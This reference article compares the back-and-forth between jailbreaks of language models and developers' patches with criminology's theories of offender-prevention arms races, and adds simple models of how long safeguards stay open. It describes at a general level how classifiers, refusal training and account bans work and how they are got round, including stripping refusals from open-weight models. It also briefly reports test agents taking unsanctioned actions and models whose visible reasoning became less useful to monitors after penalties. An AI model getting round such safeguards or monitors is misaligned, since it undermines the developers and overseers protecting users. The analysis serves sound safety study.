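# Jailbreaks and patches compared with criminology's arms races between offenders and prevention

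## What jailbreaks, patches and crime prevention have in common

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to give help its developer meant to withhold, such as working attack code or advice on making a pathogen. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI change their defences when they learn of a jailbreak, and people then look for new ones. Criminologists have described a similar back-and-forth between offenders and crime prevention since at least the 1990s, often as an arms race. For example, a new lock works until thieves find a way past it, and manufacturers then bring out another. Criminologists have decades of records on these races, while AI developers have only a few years. Whether jailbreaks follow the same course, and whether the race ever settles, depends first on what each side does and how much money and effort that takes.

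### The safeguards on a deployed model

A safeguard is anything a developer does to stop people using a model for harm. The most basic one is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but it doesn't always work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusal training.

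Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse harmless questions slightly more often. The later version runs a check that uses very little computation on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, which reduces the extra computation to about 1%.

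In account enforcement, the developer looks for patterns of misuse after it has happened and bans the people responsible. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans in that period. OpenAI also restricts some accounts without banning them, by having the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from users it considers higher risk.

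The last kind of safeguard restricts access to vetted users. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for people who defend computer systems, has two tiers. It checks applicants' identity and intended use, and approved users get fewer refusals. By late November 2026, OpenAI was relaxing refusals on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for the stricter tier, which is open to organisations but not individuals.

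Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model with strong hacking skills, describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block as a precaution. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in that margin. A narrow one unlocks some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one works for most harmful requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, said that testers care most about universal jailbreaks because a seriously harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working.

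A patch is a change that a developer makes to a deployed safeguard in response to a known jailbreak. The term comes from software, but the two kinds of patch are only loosely alike. Anthropic points out that software flaws are generally more straightforward to find and fix. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, whereas retraining a classifier only makes a jailbreak less likely to work. For example, the company's patch for a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also caused more false alarms on ordinary coding work.

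### One cycle, step by step

The cycle starts with discovery, which mainly requires skilled time from the attacker. The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes of expert time and the second over 7 hours. Part of that gap arose because the tester found and applied an already public weakness on the first system, but had to develop a new jailbreak on the second.

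Some searches take far more work and find less. Anthropic had testers attack its second-generation classifiers for over 1,700 hours, in 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Developers also pay for discoveries. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat GPT-5.5's biology safeguards (Developments Today, *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk*, 2026). That is what a developer will pay to learn of a jailbreak before anyone misuses it, and a criminal might pay a different amount for the same one.

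The jailbreak's finder can then publish it, pass it on privately, keep it or report it to the developer. Once a technique is public, other people can get it with almost no effort, which matters most for beginners. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack than the 7 hours its experts took. A draft scale that Anthropic has proposed for grading jailbreaks gives the top score for discoverability to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. It has a separate score for the labour needed to turn a known technique into a working attack.

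The work of detection falls to the developer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and openly available information as its sources of leads. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is, before banning the accounts and sharing what they learned. Outside researchers can also send jailbreaks to the company. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have set up round-the-clock teams or programmes to deal with new reports. How long detection takes depends heavily on who has the jailbreak, because a paid tester will report it while a criminal has good reason to keep it secret.

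The developer then has to patch the jailbreak, which takes staff time at first, then uses computing power and tries users' patience for as long as the patch stays in place. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier, staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed from forbidden content, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught harmful requests. The revision was meant to let more harmless questions through, so it was not strictly a patch, but retraining a classifier against a jailbreak involves much the same work. In emergencies, Anthropic plans to put preliminary measures in place as soon as it confirms how severe a jailbreak is. OpenAI also retests old jailbreaks to make sure that its safeguards still cover them.

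After the patch, attackers can vary the old technique or search for another, and the cycle begins again, though each round may take them more effort. The cycle stops with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer no longer hosts the model and so cannot patch it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users of such models can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers.

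### The offender as a decision-maker

Most theories of crime are about why some people become criminals. A smaller group is about why a particular crime happens at a particular place and time. These theories grew partly out of British government research in the 1960s and 1970s on young offenders in hostels and training schools. Researchers found that whether a youth ran away or reoffended seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on the youth's personality or background.

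The practice that followed is situational crime prevention, which reduces crime by making particular offences harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to change offenders' characters. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, adds that the measures must address highly specific forms of crime and change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They can also work by removing excuses. He credits one such measure, baggage screening at airports, with virtually eliminating aircraft hijackings.

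The practice assumes that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, though not always carefully. Clarke describes their choices as sometimes rudimentary, made with limited time, ability and information, in pursuit of common goals like money, status and excitement. That list fits jailbreaking fairly well because much of jailbreaking earns no money, and the list includes other motives.

Safeguards act on the same considerations. Refusal training and classifiers raise the effort, and account enforcement raises the risk, though losing an account is a mild penalty compared with arrest. The effect on reward is less certain. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, with its score on a test of PhD-level science falling from 74% to as low as 32%. But the universal jailbreaks found by the UK AI Security Institute produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model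 with no safeguards, so a skilled attacker may lose very little accuracy.

### How offenders respond

Displacement occurs when blocked offenders switch to another target, place, time, method or type of crime. *Step 12*, part of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's manual for crime analysts, describes how New York drug dealers moved from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings when police sent special narcotics teams into several neighbourhoods in the early 1990s. Like these dealers, offenders tend to make the easiest change available because they find it hard to adapt quickly, so displacement is usually partial.

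The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls displacement benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when they do more. Someone whose request a model has refused can easily reword it or try another model. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019), a review of cybercrime research, describes moving elsewhere as effectively "free" for online criminals compared with criminals in the physical world. If that holds for jailbreakers too, displacement should be more common among them than among burglars.

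The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the targets that a measure protects. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd describe a bus operator in the north of England that put live cameras on two of its 80 buses and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the fleet, because schoolchildren knew that some buses had cameras but not which ones. Publicity also helped, as the cameras had led to some well-publicised arrests and staff took one of the buses round local schools. Developers can exploit the same uncertainty, because users cannot see which of their requests a classifier is screening.

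Adaptation, which is slower than displacement, is the process by which offenders as a population learn to defeat a measure. Those who benefit may not be the ones the measure first stopped. Obsolescence is the measure's loss of effect as offenders learn. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 11*, bike thieves discovered that a cheap ballpoint pen could defeat a widely used and effective lock. This learning was adaptation, and it made the lock obsolescent. A published jailbreak makes a classifier less effective in the same way, but a developer can retrain the classifier for every user at once, while a lock maker has to replace locks one by one.

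### Settled races, open-ended races and victories

In a settled race, losses stay near a steady level and neither side gains from further innovation. For example, a supermarket might lose about the same small share of its stock to shoplifters every year. Another guard would cost more than the thefts he prevented, and the thieves would gain nothing from cleverer methods, so theft continues but neither side changes what it does.

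Credit card fraud in Britain looks like an open-ended race, in which each side has to keep innovating to hold its position. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that police, government and card issuers brought losses down in the mid-1990s with tighter authorisation limits in shops and safer delivery of cards by post. Losses later rose again, mainly because of counterfeiting and internet purchases, where no one inspects the card.

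An arms race can also end in outright victory, when one side more or less drops out. Safecracking was once common and is now very rare, which the criminologist Neal Shover credits to better technology. Anthropic thinks a complete victory for developers over jailbreaks is "probably impossible", since it does not expect anyone to make a model fully resistant to them. Attackers can win more easily. Once someone has stripped the refusals from an open-weight model, its developer can do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

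A single measurement cannot show whether an arms race is settled or open-ended. A quiet year might mean that both sides have stopped innovating, or that both are innovating quickly and cancelling each other out. The effort each side puts into new methods is a better guide. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, which suggests the race was not settled. But the model was also much better at hacking than its predecessors, so some of that effort went into protecting a more valuable target.

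### Who the offenders are

Four groups try to get round safeguards: criminals, state operators, hobbyists and paid testers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the first two, describing operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals. Hobbyists do it for the challenge or the reputation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a self-styled AI hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic disputed that it was a real one. Fable 5's testers came from Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations, and they attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours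 before release.

Most measured jailbreaks come from testers and hobbyists. Fable 5 is an extreme case. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the period it covered, apart from one instance of illicit distillation (training another model on the first one's answers), so the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 come from people who reported or announced them. Criminals may have others that Anthropic has not detected.

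This limits what the measurements can show about crime, but much less for effort than for risk and reward. Situational crime prevention draws no hard line between criminals and everyone else, and a task that takes an expert tester 7 hours will probably take an equally skilled criminal about as long, so testers' hours are a fair guide to effort. But a tester who fails still gets paid or, at worst, misses a bounty, and doesn't risk an account ban. The rewards are different too, since a criminal wants the stolen data or the working malware rather than the jailbreak itself.

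The biggest gap concerns displacement, in which offenders switch to easier targets. Records of how long testers took to break a model don't show this, because testers must stay with their assigned model until the contract ends, while a criminal can give up after ten minutes and try a less protected one.

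## The criminological theory of arms races

The most detailed criminological account of arms races comes from Paul Ekblom, who was a researcher at the Home Office, the British interior ministry. He wrote mainly for designers of products, buildings and computer systems, who are used to thinking about how customers will use their designs but seldom consider how thieves will. In *Gearing Up Against Crime* (Ekblom 1997, *International Journal of Risk, Security and Crime Prevention*), he argued that offenders usually adapt to preventive measures, so designers have to keep improving them. In *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?* (Ekblom 1999, *Studies on Crime and Crime Prevention*), he looked for lessons in older contests, such as those between predators and prey or between rival armies.

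### How offenders defeat a design

In Ekblom's framework, a crime happens when several things come together, including a motivated offender, a vulnerable target and the absence of anyone able to step in. A preventive measure breaks up that combination, but it always depends on an assumption about what offenders can do. Someone who relies on a locked door assumes that the burglar has no key and can't pick the lock. If offenders gain a tool or skill that the designer did not allow for, the measure fails even though it hasn't changed.

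Ekblom gives an example in *Future Imperfect*, a short article from the winter of 2001–02. Oddly shaped bolts that ordinary spanners couldn't grip protected the fittings in public buildings, until mail-order catalogues began advertising a universal socket spanner that could grip them.

A design can also fail from the start because the designer ignored or underestimated what criminals could already do. Ekblom calls this design failure and reserves "obsolescence" for designs that worked until offenders' tools and techniques improved. Safeguards on language models can fail in either way. The UK AI Security Institute's testers broke the biology safeguards of two systems. The first had a weakness that was already public, which was a design failure. The second required a new jailbreak, the kind of work that makes a safeguard obsolete.

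Few offenders do such work themselves. Ekblom describes a few skilled and determined people who study a product, sometimes by buying or renting one, until they find its weak point. Many more amateurs then pick up their methods. In one of his examples, a maths student cracks a satellite television company's security code and spreads the procedure on the internet. The company's revenue then falls drastically, whereas the student alone would have cost it one subscription.

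Ekblom admitted that his evidence here was anecdotal. Researchers who interviewed offenders had paid little attention to how these offenders develop new methods or pass them on, so he could not say how many innovators there are or how fast a method spreads.

### Why knowledge of what works is a "wasting asset"

Ekblom called knowledge of what works in crime prevention a wasting asset, meaning that it loses value over time, like a fixed-term lease. He had already expressed the idea in his 1997 paper, where he wrote that any given measure was certain to become obsolete eventually.

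Suppose a careful study had shown that the odd bolts reduced thefts. Its finding would have been correct, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it after the new spanner went on sale. For this reason Ekblom, in *From the Source to the Mainstream Is Uphill*, a later chapter on how practitioners share what they know, says that a store of knowledge about what used to work is worse than useless. Test results for safeguards go out of date in the same way. Anthropic's results for its first classifiers show how the classifiers did against the attacks in that test, and attackers have had time to learn since.

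Preventive measures can be lost to social and technical change as well as to offenders, as in Ekblom's history of the shop. For some decades, small shops where staff served customers across a counter were almost perfect at preventing theft. Thieves never found a way to beat them, but they lost out to supermarkets, which sold far more goods and could tolerate much more shoplifting.

The claim that every preventive measure will become obsolete is almost impossible to refute, because even a lock that has held for fifty years could still fail later. The claim becomes testable only when it concerns how quickly a measure loses its effect and what speeds or slows that loss. Speed also matters when deciding whether a measure is worth adopting. Ekblom thought that even short-lived measures were worth having because crime grows if nobody restrains it, and he gave the example of the fake coins that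 people fed into ticket machines on the London Underground.

### What speeds each side up

New technology gives offenders better tools and more things to steal. Ekblom's examples from 1997 are the cordless drill, which helped thieves break into phone boxes, and the mobile phone, which had an extremely high theft rate when it was new. His colleague Ken Pease used the term "crime harvest" for episodes like this, in which a manufacturer launches a product without thinking about crime, thieves take advantage, and designers then retrofit security.

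Communication between offenders and uniformity among targets matter as much as tools. The internet lets offenders exchange methods. If every house on an estate has the same lock, a burglar who learns to open one can open them all, which Ekblom compares to potato blight spreading through a field of identical plants. A popular language model is an extreme case of uniformity because a jailbreak that works for one user will often work for everyone else.

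The speed of prevention depends on how soon designers hear about a failure and can replace what failed. Companies are often slow to report crimes against them because they fear embarrassment. Physical goods are slow to replace because they belong to many private owners, and insurance reduces the owners' incentive to upgrade. Ekblom recommended software upgrades as the example to follow. A developer that hosts its own model comes close to this ideal.

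Ekblom expected the "breathing space" before offenders get round a new measure to shrink, because technology was changing ever faster. He gave no figures, but he also argued that criminals have to keep up with change, that they are often a few upgrades behind, and that designers may fix a weakness before criminals learn about it. In 1997 he thought information technology would probably favour neither side in the long run. The theory therefore gives reason to expect both sides to move faster, but it doesn't settle whether a typical measure will last for less time than its predecessors.

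### His advice to designers

Ekblom wanted designers to "think thief", for example by interviewing offenders, hiring a retired one or letting people attack a prototype before it went on sale. He also wanted them to consider how offenders might respond to a new measure, since a strong lock is of little use on a door whose frame gives way to a kick. But he warned them against paying for protection against professional criminals where most local offenders are amateurs. Developers of language models follow his advice about prototypes when they pay testers to attack a model before release.

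He also wanted standards that specify how long a product must resist attack and leave the method to the manufacturer. A lock might have to withstand 20 kg of force and 20 minutes of expert picking. Manufacturers would then produce many different locks, so a burglar could not learn one trick that opened them all. The number of hours expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak is a similar measure, although no rule requires developers to reach a set number.

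Because preventive measures lose their effect over time, Ekblom advised designers to plan for replacing them. They can make products easy to upgrade and have the next security system ready for when the current one fails. Where possible, they should choose measures that stay hard to defeat even for an offender who knows exactly how they work. His example is encryption, where an offender who knows the method still needs the computing power to break the code.

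His advice on how forceful prevention should be is less consistent. One lesson he took from medicine is to kill all the bacteria with a full course of antibiotics before any can evolve resistance. Another is to use small doses that put little pressure on the bacteria to evolve and leave the body to do the rest. By analogy, gentle crime prevention could wear offenders down without forcing them to learn anything new. Which lesson applies presumably depends on whether a complete victory is possible. Anthropic thinks it probably isn't for jailbreaks, which favours the gentle approach. But a deliberately weak safeguard also lets more misuse through, and hardly anyone would accept that when the misuse is help with a biological weapon.

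Sometimes the best option is to leave the arms race. Ekblom gives the example of British motorists evading vehicle tax, when a paper disc displayed on the vehicle showed that the tax had been paid. The government could abolish the disc and collect the money through fuel tax, leaving motorists nothing to evade. Restricting a model's most dangerous abilities to vetted users is a partial version of this approach. It puts those abilities out of the general public's reach, though an impostor may still pass the vetting.

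### General principles and particular applications

In a later chapter, Ekblom separates the general principles of prevention from the methods that put them into practice. One principle is "discouragement through increased effort". In a street of terraced houses, it might mean keeping burglars out of the back alley, and the method could be a galvanised gate with ten bars. Ekblom compares the principle to a genotype, the information in an organism's genes, and the gate to a phenotype, the body that grows from those genes in a particular environment.

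Crime prevention projects can do worse when practitioners copy a successful project's methods without its underlying principle. A project on the Kirkholt estate in England was highly successful against burglary, and several other places tried to repeat it. The criminologist Nick Tilley found that the copies did much worse, partly because they used Kirkholt's methods in places with different houses, neighbours and burglars. A more faithful copy would have kept Kirkholt's approach of protecting people who had already been victims, but worked out new details for each place.

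According to Ekblom, principles should also last longer because they cover a much wider range of circumstances and offenders are less likely to make them obsolete. A regulation can require a door made of 5 mm manganese steel, or one that withstands current tools for three minutes. If a new cutting torch made the steel door obsolete, the second rule would still require the manufacturer to find a better door.

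A principle as broad as "make crime harder" lasts forever only because nobody could defeat it. Attackers always face a particular door or classifier, so a fair comparison must be between safeguards that are all in use but differ in breadth. Anthropic's patch of June 2026, which blocked one reported technique, is near the narrow end. A classifier trained to recognise a whole category of harmful content, however the user phrases the request, is much broader.

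### What the theory takes from biology

The biological idea of an arms race owes much to Dawkins and Krebs's 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species*. When predators evolve an advantage, such as speed, prey that can still escape them leave more offspring. As the prey improve over generations, they put pressure on the predators to improve too, and this cycle can become a runaway escalation.

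The two sides of an arms race need not be under equal pressure. Dawkins and Krebs named this the life-dinner principle. According to Wiktionary, the name refers to a fable of Aesop's in which the rabbit outruns the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Selection for speed is stronger among rabbits because losing the race ends a rabbit's chance to breed but not a fox's.

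A rabbit chased by a fox runs for its life, while the fox runs only for its dinner. With jailbreaks it is harder to say which side has more at stake. An attacker whose request the model refuses loses a few minutes, or at worst an account. But the developer's survival isn't at stake either, since most jailbreaks do little damage and the victims of a serious one would mostly be other people. The developer's stake depends on how far customers, courts and governments would hold it responsible, a factor with no equivalent in the rabbit's case.

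Dawkins and Krebs also listed how a race can end. One species may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its best possible design and stop evolving, which prevents the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a point where neither gains from further change, as they suggest for flowers and bees. Or the race may cycle without a stable end. Ekblom's 1999 paper gives a military example of such a cycle, in which firearms drove armour off the battlefield and it later returned with the tank. OpenAI's practice of retesting old jailbreaks makes sense if attackers might return to methods that had stopped working.

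Ekblom also borrows the Red Queen, who tells Alice in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* that she must run to stay in the same place. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen used her as an image of evolution, in which a species has to keep adapting to survive among others that are adapting too. For Ekblom, preventers are in a similar open-ended race with offenders, and crime prevention measures become obsolete if preventers stop adapting.

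Ekblom thought that some arms races slow down. Crime can approach a level that preventers cannot lower, given the money, freedom and privacy people would have to give up for more security, and that offenders cannot raise, given the risk and effort. Mathematical models formalize this balance. In nature, such balances can last for very long periods until an outside change, such as a shift in climate, upsets them. People keep upsetting theirs with new technology, so he regarded any balance between offenders and preventers as temporary.

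### How well the comparison holds

Ekblom defended the comparison between crime and biological evolution by arguing that both involve lasting conflict between parties that vary, adapt and pass on what worked. In crime, people mostly pass on ideas. He called these "memes", Dawkins's term for pieces of culture, such as songs or ways of picking locks, that people copy from each other and that spread or die out much as genes do. He accepted that evolution and crime were related but not identical processes.

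One major difference between biological and human arms races is foresight. Bacteria evolve resistance one mutation at a time, and each step has to bring an immediate advantage, whereas a person can accept a loss today for a bigger gain next year. People can also plan for a measure to become obsolete, as the Allies did during the Second World War when they introduced a radio navigation aid for their bombers on the assumption that the Germans would need six months to work it out and counter it.

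Both sides can plan this way with jailbreaks. An attacker who finds a good one can save it for an occasion that justifies using it up. A developer can attack its own safeguard and fix the weaknesses before anyone outside sees them, as Anthropic did with its second-generation classifiers. Counting public jailbreaks will therefore miss part of the race.

People also copy each other far more freely than animals do. An inherited improvement can only be passed to the next generation, while a method of crime can spread between strangers within hours. Copying can also help the other side, since a developer can train a classifier on a jailbreak as soon as an attacker publishes it. A jailbreak therefore stays useful for longer if attackers keep it secret, at least where the developer is watching for published ones.

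The biological comparison is therefore a poor guide to timing, and the history of shells and crabs can't be used to predict how many weeks a classifier will last. It is also misleading about extinction, because a lost species is gone for good, while a criminal trade can return if someone relearns it. Unlike evolving species, people can sometimes agree to stop. Ekblom cites arms control treaties, and suggests that police and criminals in Britain had each tacitly limited their use of guns.

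The reasoning about trade-offs holds up best. A cheetah cannot become much faster without becoming so light that its prey might injure it or hyenas might steal its kill. Ekblom argues that arms races of all kinds slow down when a side would lose more than it gained by improving further. This argument depends only on the parties facing trade-offs, not on genes, so it also applies to a developer that could block more jailbreaks only by refusing more of its customers' harmless questions, and to an attacker who could work on a jailbreak for another week or read a textbook instead.

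### Breaches and the ecology of crime

The Swiss criminologist Martin Killias proposes a somewhat different theory of crime waves, law-making and prevention in *The Opening and Closing of Breaches* (2006). In his account, new technology opens a breach, or new opportunity for crime, and law or better design later closes it.

The sequence resembles the crime harvest, except that a breach eventually closes. If jailbreaks are a breach that opened with the release of chatbots, misuse should surge and later fall once developers and lawmakers have dealt with it. Ekblom instead expects offenders who have lost one opening to look for another. The two accounts are compatible if each new product opens its own breach and the arms race is the whole series of breaches. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to observe misuse after a major improvement in safeguards, before any new model or technique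 reopens the contest. If misuse stayed low for a long time, that would support Killias's account.

Lawrence Cohen, Bryan Vila and Richard Machalek studied expropriative crime, in which the offender takes something of value from someone else. They used evolutionary ecology, which examines how living things adapt to their surroundings and to each other. In a 1995 paper quoted by Ekblom, they argued that evolutionary analysis can apply to crime because people pass on criminal strategies through culture, and culture is a system of inheritance. They called the crime policy of their time "hopelessly static" and wanted prevention to change faster than criminal methods.

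Their attention to the method itself is a useful addition. Ekblom takes from them a list of traits a criminal method can have, such as being hard to detect, easy to pass to other offenders, or mutable (offenders can alter it to get round a countermeasure). The worst jailbreak method is probably one that is both easy to pass on and mutable, because beginners could use it at once and each patch would only lead to a new version. They also proposed monitoring for new crime methods, as health authorities do for new diseases. Developers' threat intelligence teams now do something similar for their own models.

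### Five predictions for jailbreaks

The five predictions below, and the results that would count against each, are this reference's own, derived from these writers' work. The writers were not discussing language models and did not list predictions themselves.

If jailbreaks follow the pattern Ekblom described in 1997, in which amateurs pick up the research of professionals, a few skilled people should find most new jailbreaks and many less skilled people should then copy them. This prediction would be wrong if most people who get past a safeguard had worked out their own method, or if publishing a jailbreak made little difference to how many people used it. It might also stop being true if an AI system could find a new jailbreak for anyone who asked, because beginners would no longer need to copy an expert.

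**Obsolescence.** A safeguard that its developer leaves unchanged should stop fewer attacks over time. This prediction also comes from the 1997 paper, which claims that every measure eventually becomes obsolete. The best test would be to attack the same safeguard on the same model at two dates, with equally skilled attackers who know whatever is public at the time. If the safeguard did as well on the second date, after a long period of serious attack, that would count against the prediction. An improvement from one model to the next would not, because the developer has changed the safeguards in between. Since "eventually" has no deadline, the sensible limit is the model's working life, because nobody needs the safeguard after the developer retires the model.

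**Partial displacement.** The prediction is that when a safeguard blocks people, some will try another method or model and the rest will give up. Ekblom relied on reviews of crime prevention projects, which found that displacement was at worst partial. Evidence that nearly everyone moved elsewhere and got what they wanted, or that nearly everyone gave up, would count against the prediction. It is the least secure of the five predictions for AI, because the reviews date from the early 1990s or before and moving elsewhere is easier online.

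Ekblom's chapter on general principles and particular methods is the basis for the prediction that broad safeguards should outlast narrow ones. Evidence that narrow patches typically survive as long as broad classifiers under comparable attack would count against it. The attacks must be comparable, since a patch may survive only because attackers have lost interest in that technique. Ekblom's warning about uniformity is also a reason to doubt the prediction, because a broad safeguard that protects everything is a more rewarding target, and a universal jailbreak would defeat it across a whole domain at once.

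The race between jailbreaks and patches should settle only if further innovation is no longer worthwhile for either side and no large change disturbs the balance. This prediction combines Ekblom's provisional equilibrium with the endings that Dawkins and Krebs describe. It would be wrong if the success rate of jailbreaks and the effort on both sides stayed steady while developers kept releasing much more capable models. It would also be wrong if both sides kept innovating after models and tools had stopped changing and innovation was no longer worthwhile. Developers now release new models so often that such stable conditions hardly exist, so evidence will have to come mostly from mathematical models and older crimes.

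### What criminologists have written about AI

Criminologists have so far been more interested in what AI systems do than in the people who attack them. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) notes that earlier work treated AI as a tool for researchers or criminals, and argues that criminologists should now study AI agents as participants in society that can break rules. He is particularly concerned with harm that might arise when many agents interact without a human in between.

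His review includes an earlier classification by Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas, who distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Crimes against AI are attacks that exploit a weakness in an AI system. Jailbreaks fit this category imperfectly, because most people who jailbreak a model have no interest in harming it. A fraudster who jailbreaks a model to write scam emails goes on to commit a crime with AI, and the jailbreak is only one step in the fraud.

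In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examine 18 incidents in which AI agents departed from their instructions or constraints. For example, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The authors call the systems "deviant" and avoid "criminal", which implies intent. They find that situational crime prevention fits the incidents comparatively well. One reason may be that it concerns opportunities and controls, so applying it doesn't require judging a machine's motives.

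Their article also describes something like an arms race with the AI system in the offender's place. In experiments by other researchers, penalising a model for what it wrote in its visible reasoning made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Unlike a jailbreak, though, this case involves no human offender, and it lacks the copying and displacement that Ekblom describes among people.

Other writers come closer to jailbreaks but do not test a theory on them. *The New Actor* (2025), in the journal *Criminology, Criminal Justice, Law & Society*, concludes that crimes committed with AI still fit existing criminological frameworks, though the theories will need to adapt. In *Breaking the machine*, written for the United Nations' crime research institute, Leimgruber and Lazar (2026) describe an early role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT as social manipulation more than technical exploitation. In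 *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, a security researcher describes a "rat race" in which attackers and defenders keep outdoing each other. This is the same idea as the Red Queen, but it is not linked to criminology. A brief search found no study that tests arms-race theory on jailbreaks.

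## Mathematical models of when a race settles

The race between jailbreaks and patches may settle only under certain conditions, and mathematical models can help show what they are. The models below cover how long jailbreaks stay open, whether attacks are speeding up, when attackers give up, and which side gains when both invest more. Most of the examples use made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

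### How long a model stays open to attack

The simplest model is this reference's own illustration. Suppose attackers need D hours on average to find a working jailbreak, and the developer patches it P hours after they find it. The attackers then start searching again. Each cycle lasts P + D hours and a jailbreak works for P of them, so the model is open to attack for this share of the time:

P / (P + D)

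The UK AI Security Institute measured the first two discovery times in the table. The third is 200 times longer than the second.

| Time to find a jailbreak (D) | Time to patch it (P) | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 336 hours (two weeks) | 99.95% |
| 7 hours | 336 hours | 98% |
| 1,400 hours | 336 hours | 19% |
| 7 hours | 24 hours | 77% |

If finding a jailbreak takes 7 hours instead of 10 minutes, 42 times as long, the model is still vulnerable almost all the time. Its safeguards hold for a total of about a week per year, up from about four hours. Slower discovery helps little while patching is slow, because the share of time the safeguards hold depends on the ratio of discovery time to patching time. They hold half the time only when finding a jailbreak takes as long as patching one.

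A patch time of 24 hours is ambitious but conceivable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly identified jailbreaks. But P also includes the time before the developer notices a jailbreak, so fast patching helps little without fast detection. If a jailbreak goes undetected for 30 days and the patch takes one more, the model is open 99% of the time at D = 7.

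The formula assumes that attackers stop searching while they have a jailbreak that works. If they keep searching, and discoveries come at random, several jailbreaks can be open at once. The share of time the model is open is then 1 − e^(−P/D), which raises the figure in the last row of the table from 77% to 97%. More attackers also shorten D. Ten separate teams that each need 1,400 hours to find a jailbreak will together find one every 140 hours. With two-week patching, this raises the share of time the model is open from 19% to 71% under the original formula.

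These jailbreaks must be distinct, though, because one patch may block ten versions of the same trick. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how much it costs to break different models, therefore discounts near-duplicates when it counts successful jailbreaks.

D is also measured in calendar time, while testers usually report hours of work. One person working 40 hours a week would need about eight months to put in 1,400 hours, which would reduce the open share from 19% to about 5%. The model's most serious omission is that it doesn't let attackers give up, however long the search takes.

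### The progress curve

A second approach needs only the dates of attacks. In the journal *Science*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) described a pattern in the timing of fatal attacks by insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq and by terrorist groups worldwide. They used a progress curve, a formula that industrial researchers use to describe how production speeds up with practice:

nth interval = first interval × n^(−b)

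Here n counts the intervals between successive attacks, and b measures how fast the attacks escalate. If the first interval is 60 days, the later ones are as follows.

| b | 1st interval | 4th | 9th | 16th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (speeding up) | 60 days | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 0 (steady) | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| −0.5 (slowing down) | 60 days | 120 | 180 | 240 |

The 2011 preprint *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* describes the team's method. The team used data on coalition troop deaths in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, both until the summer of 2010. For each province, the researchers listed the days on which hostile action killed at least one soldier, measured the gaps between those days and fitted the curve to them. Most values of b were spread around 0.5, and a few were above 1.

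Their explanation is a version of the Red Queen's race in which one side can get ahead. The insurgents have a lead over the army that changes after each fatal day, and the larger the lead, the more often they kill. If each change is random, like a coin toss, the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of fatal days, which gives b = 0.5. The value of b is 1 if the army never adapts, because the lead then grows after every fatal day, and about 0 if the army counters every advance, because the lead then stays near zero.

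The other two cases in the table also occurred. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reports that the rate of fatal attacks stayed steady in Kabul and Zabul, which the researchers took as a sign that the army was containing the escalation. In Iraq, the intervals generally lengthened after the American troop surge, and b was negative if the count restarted from that point.

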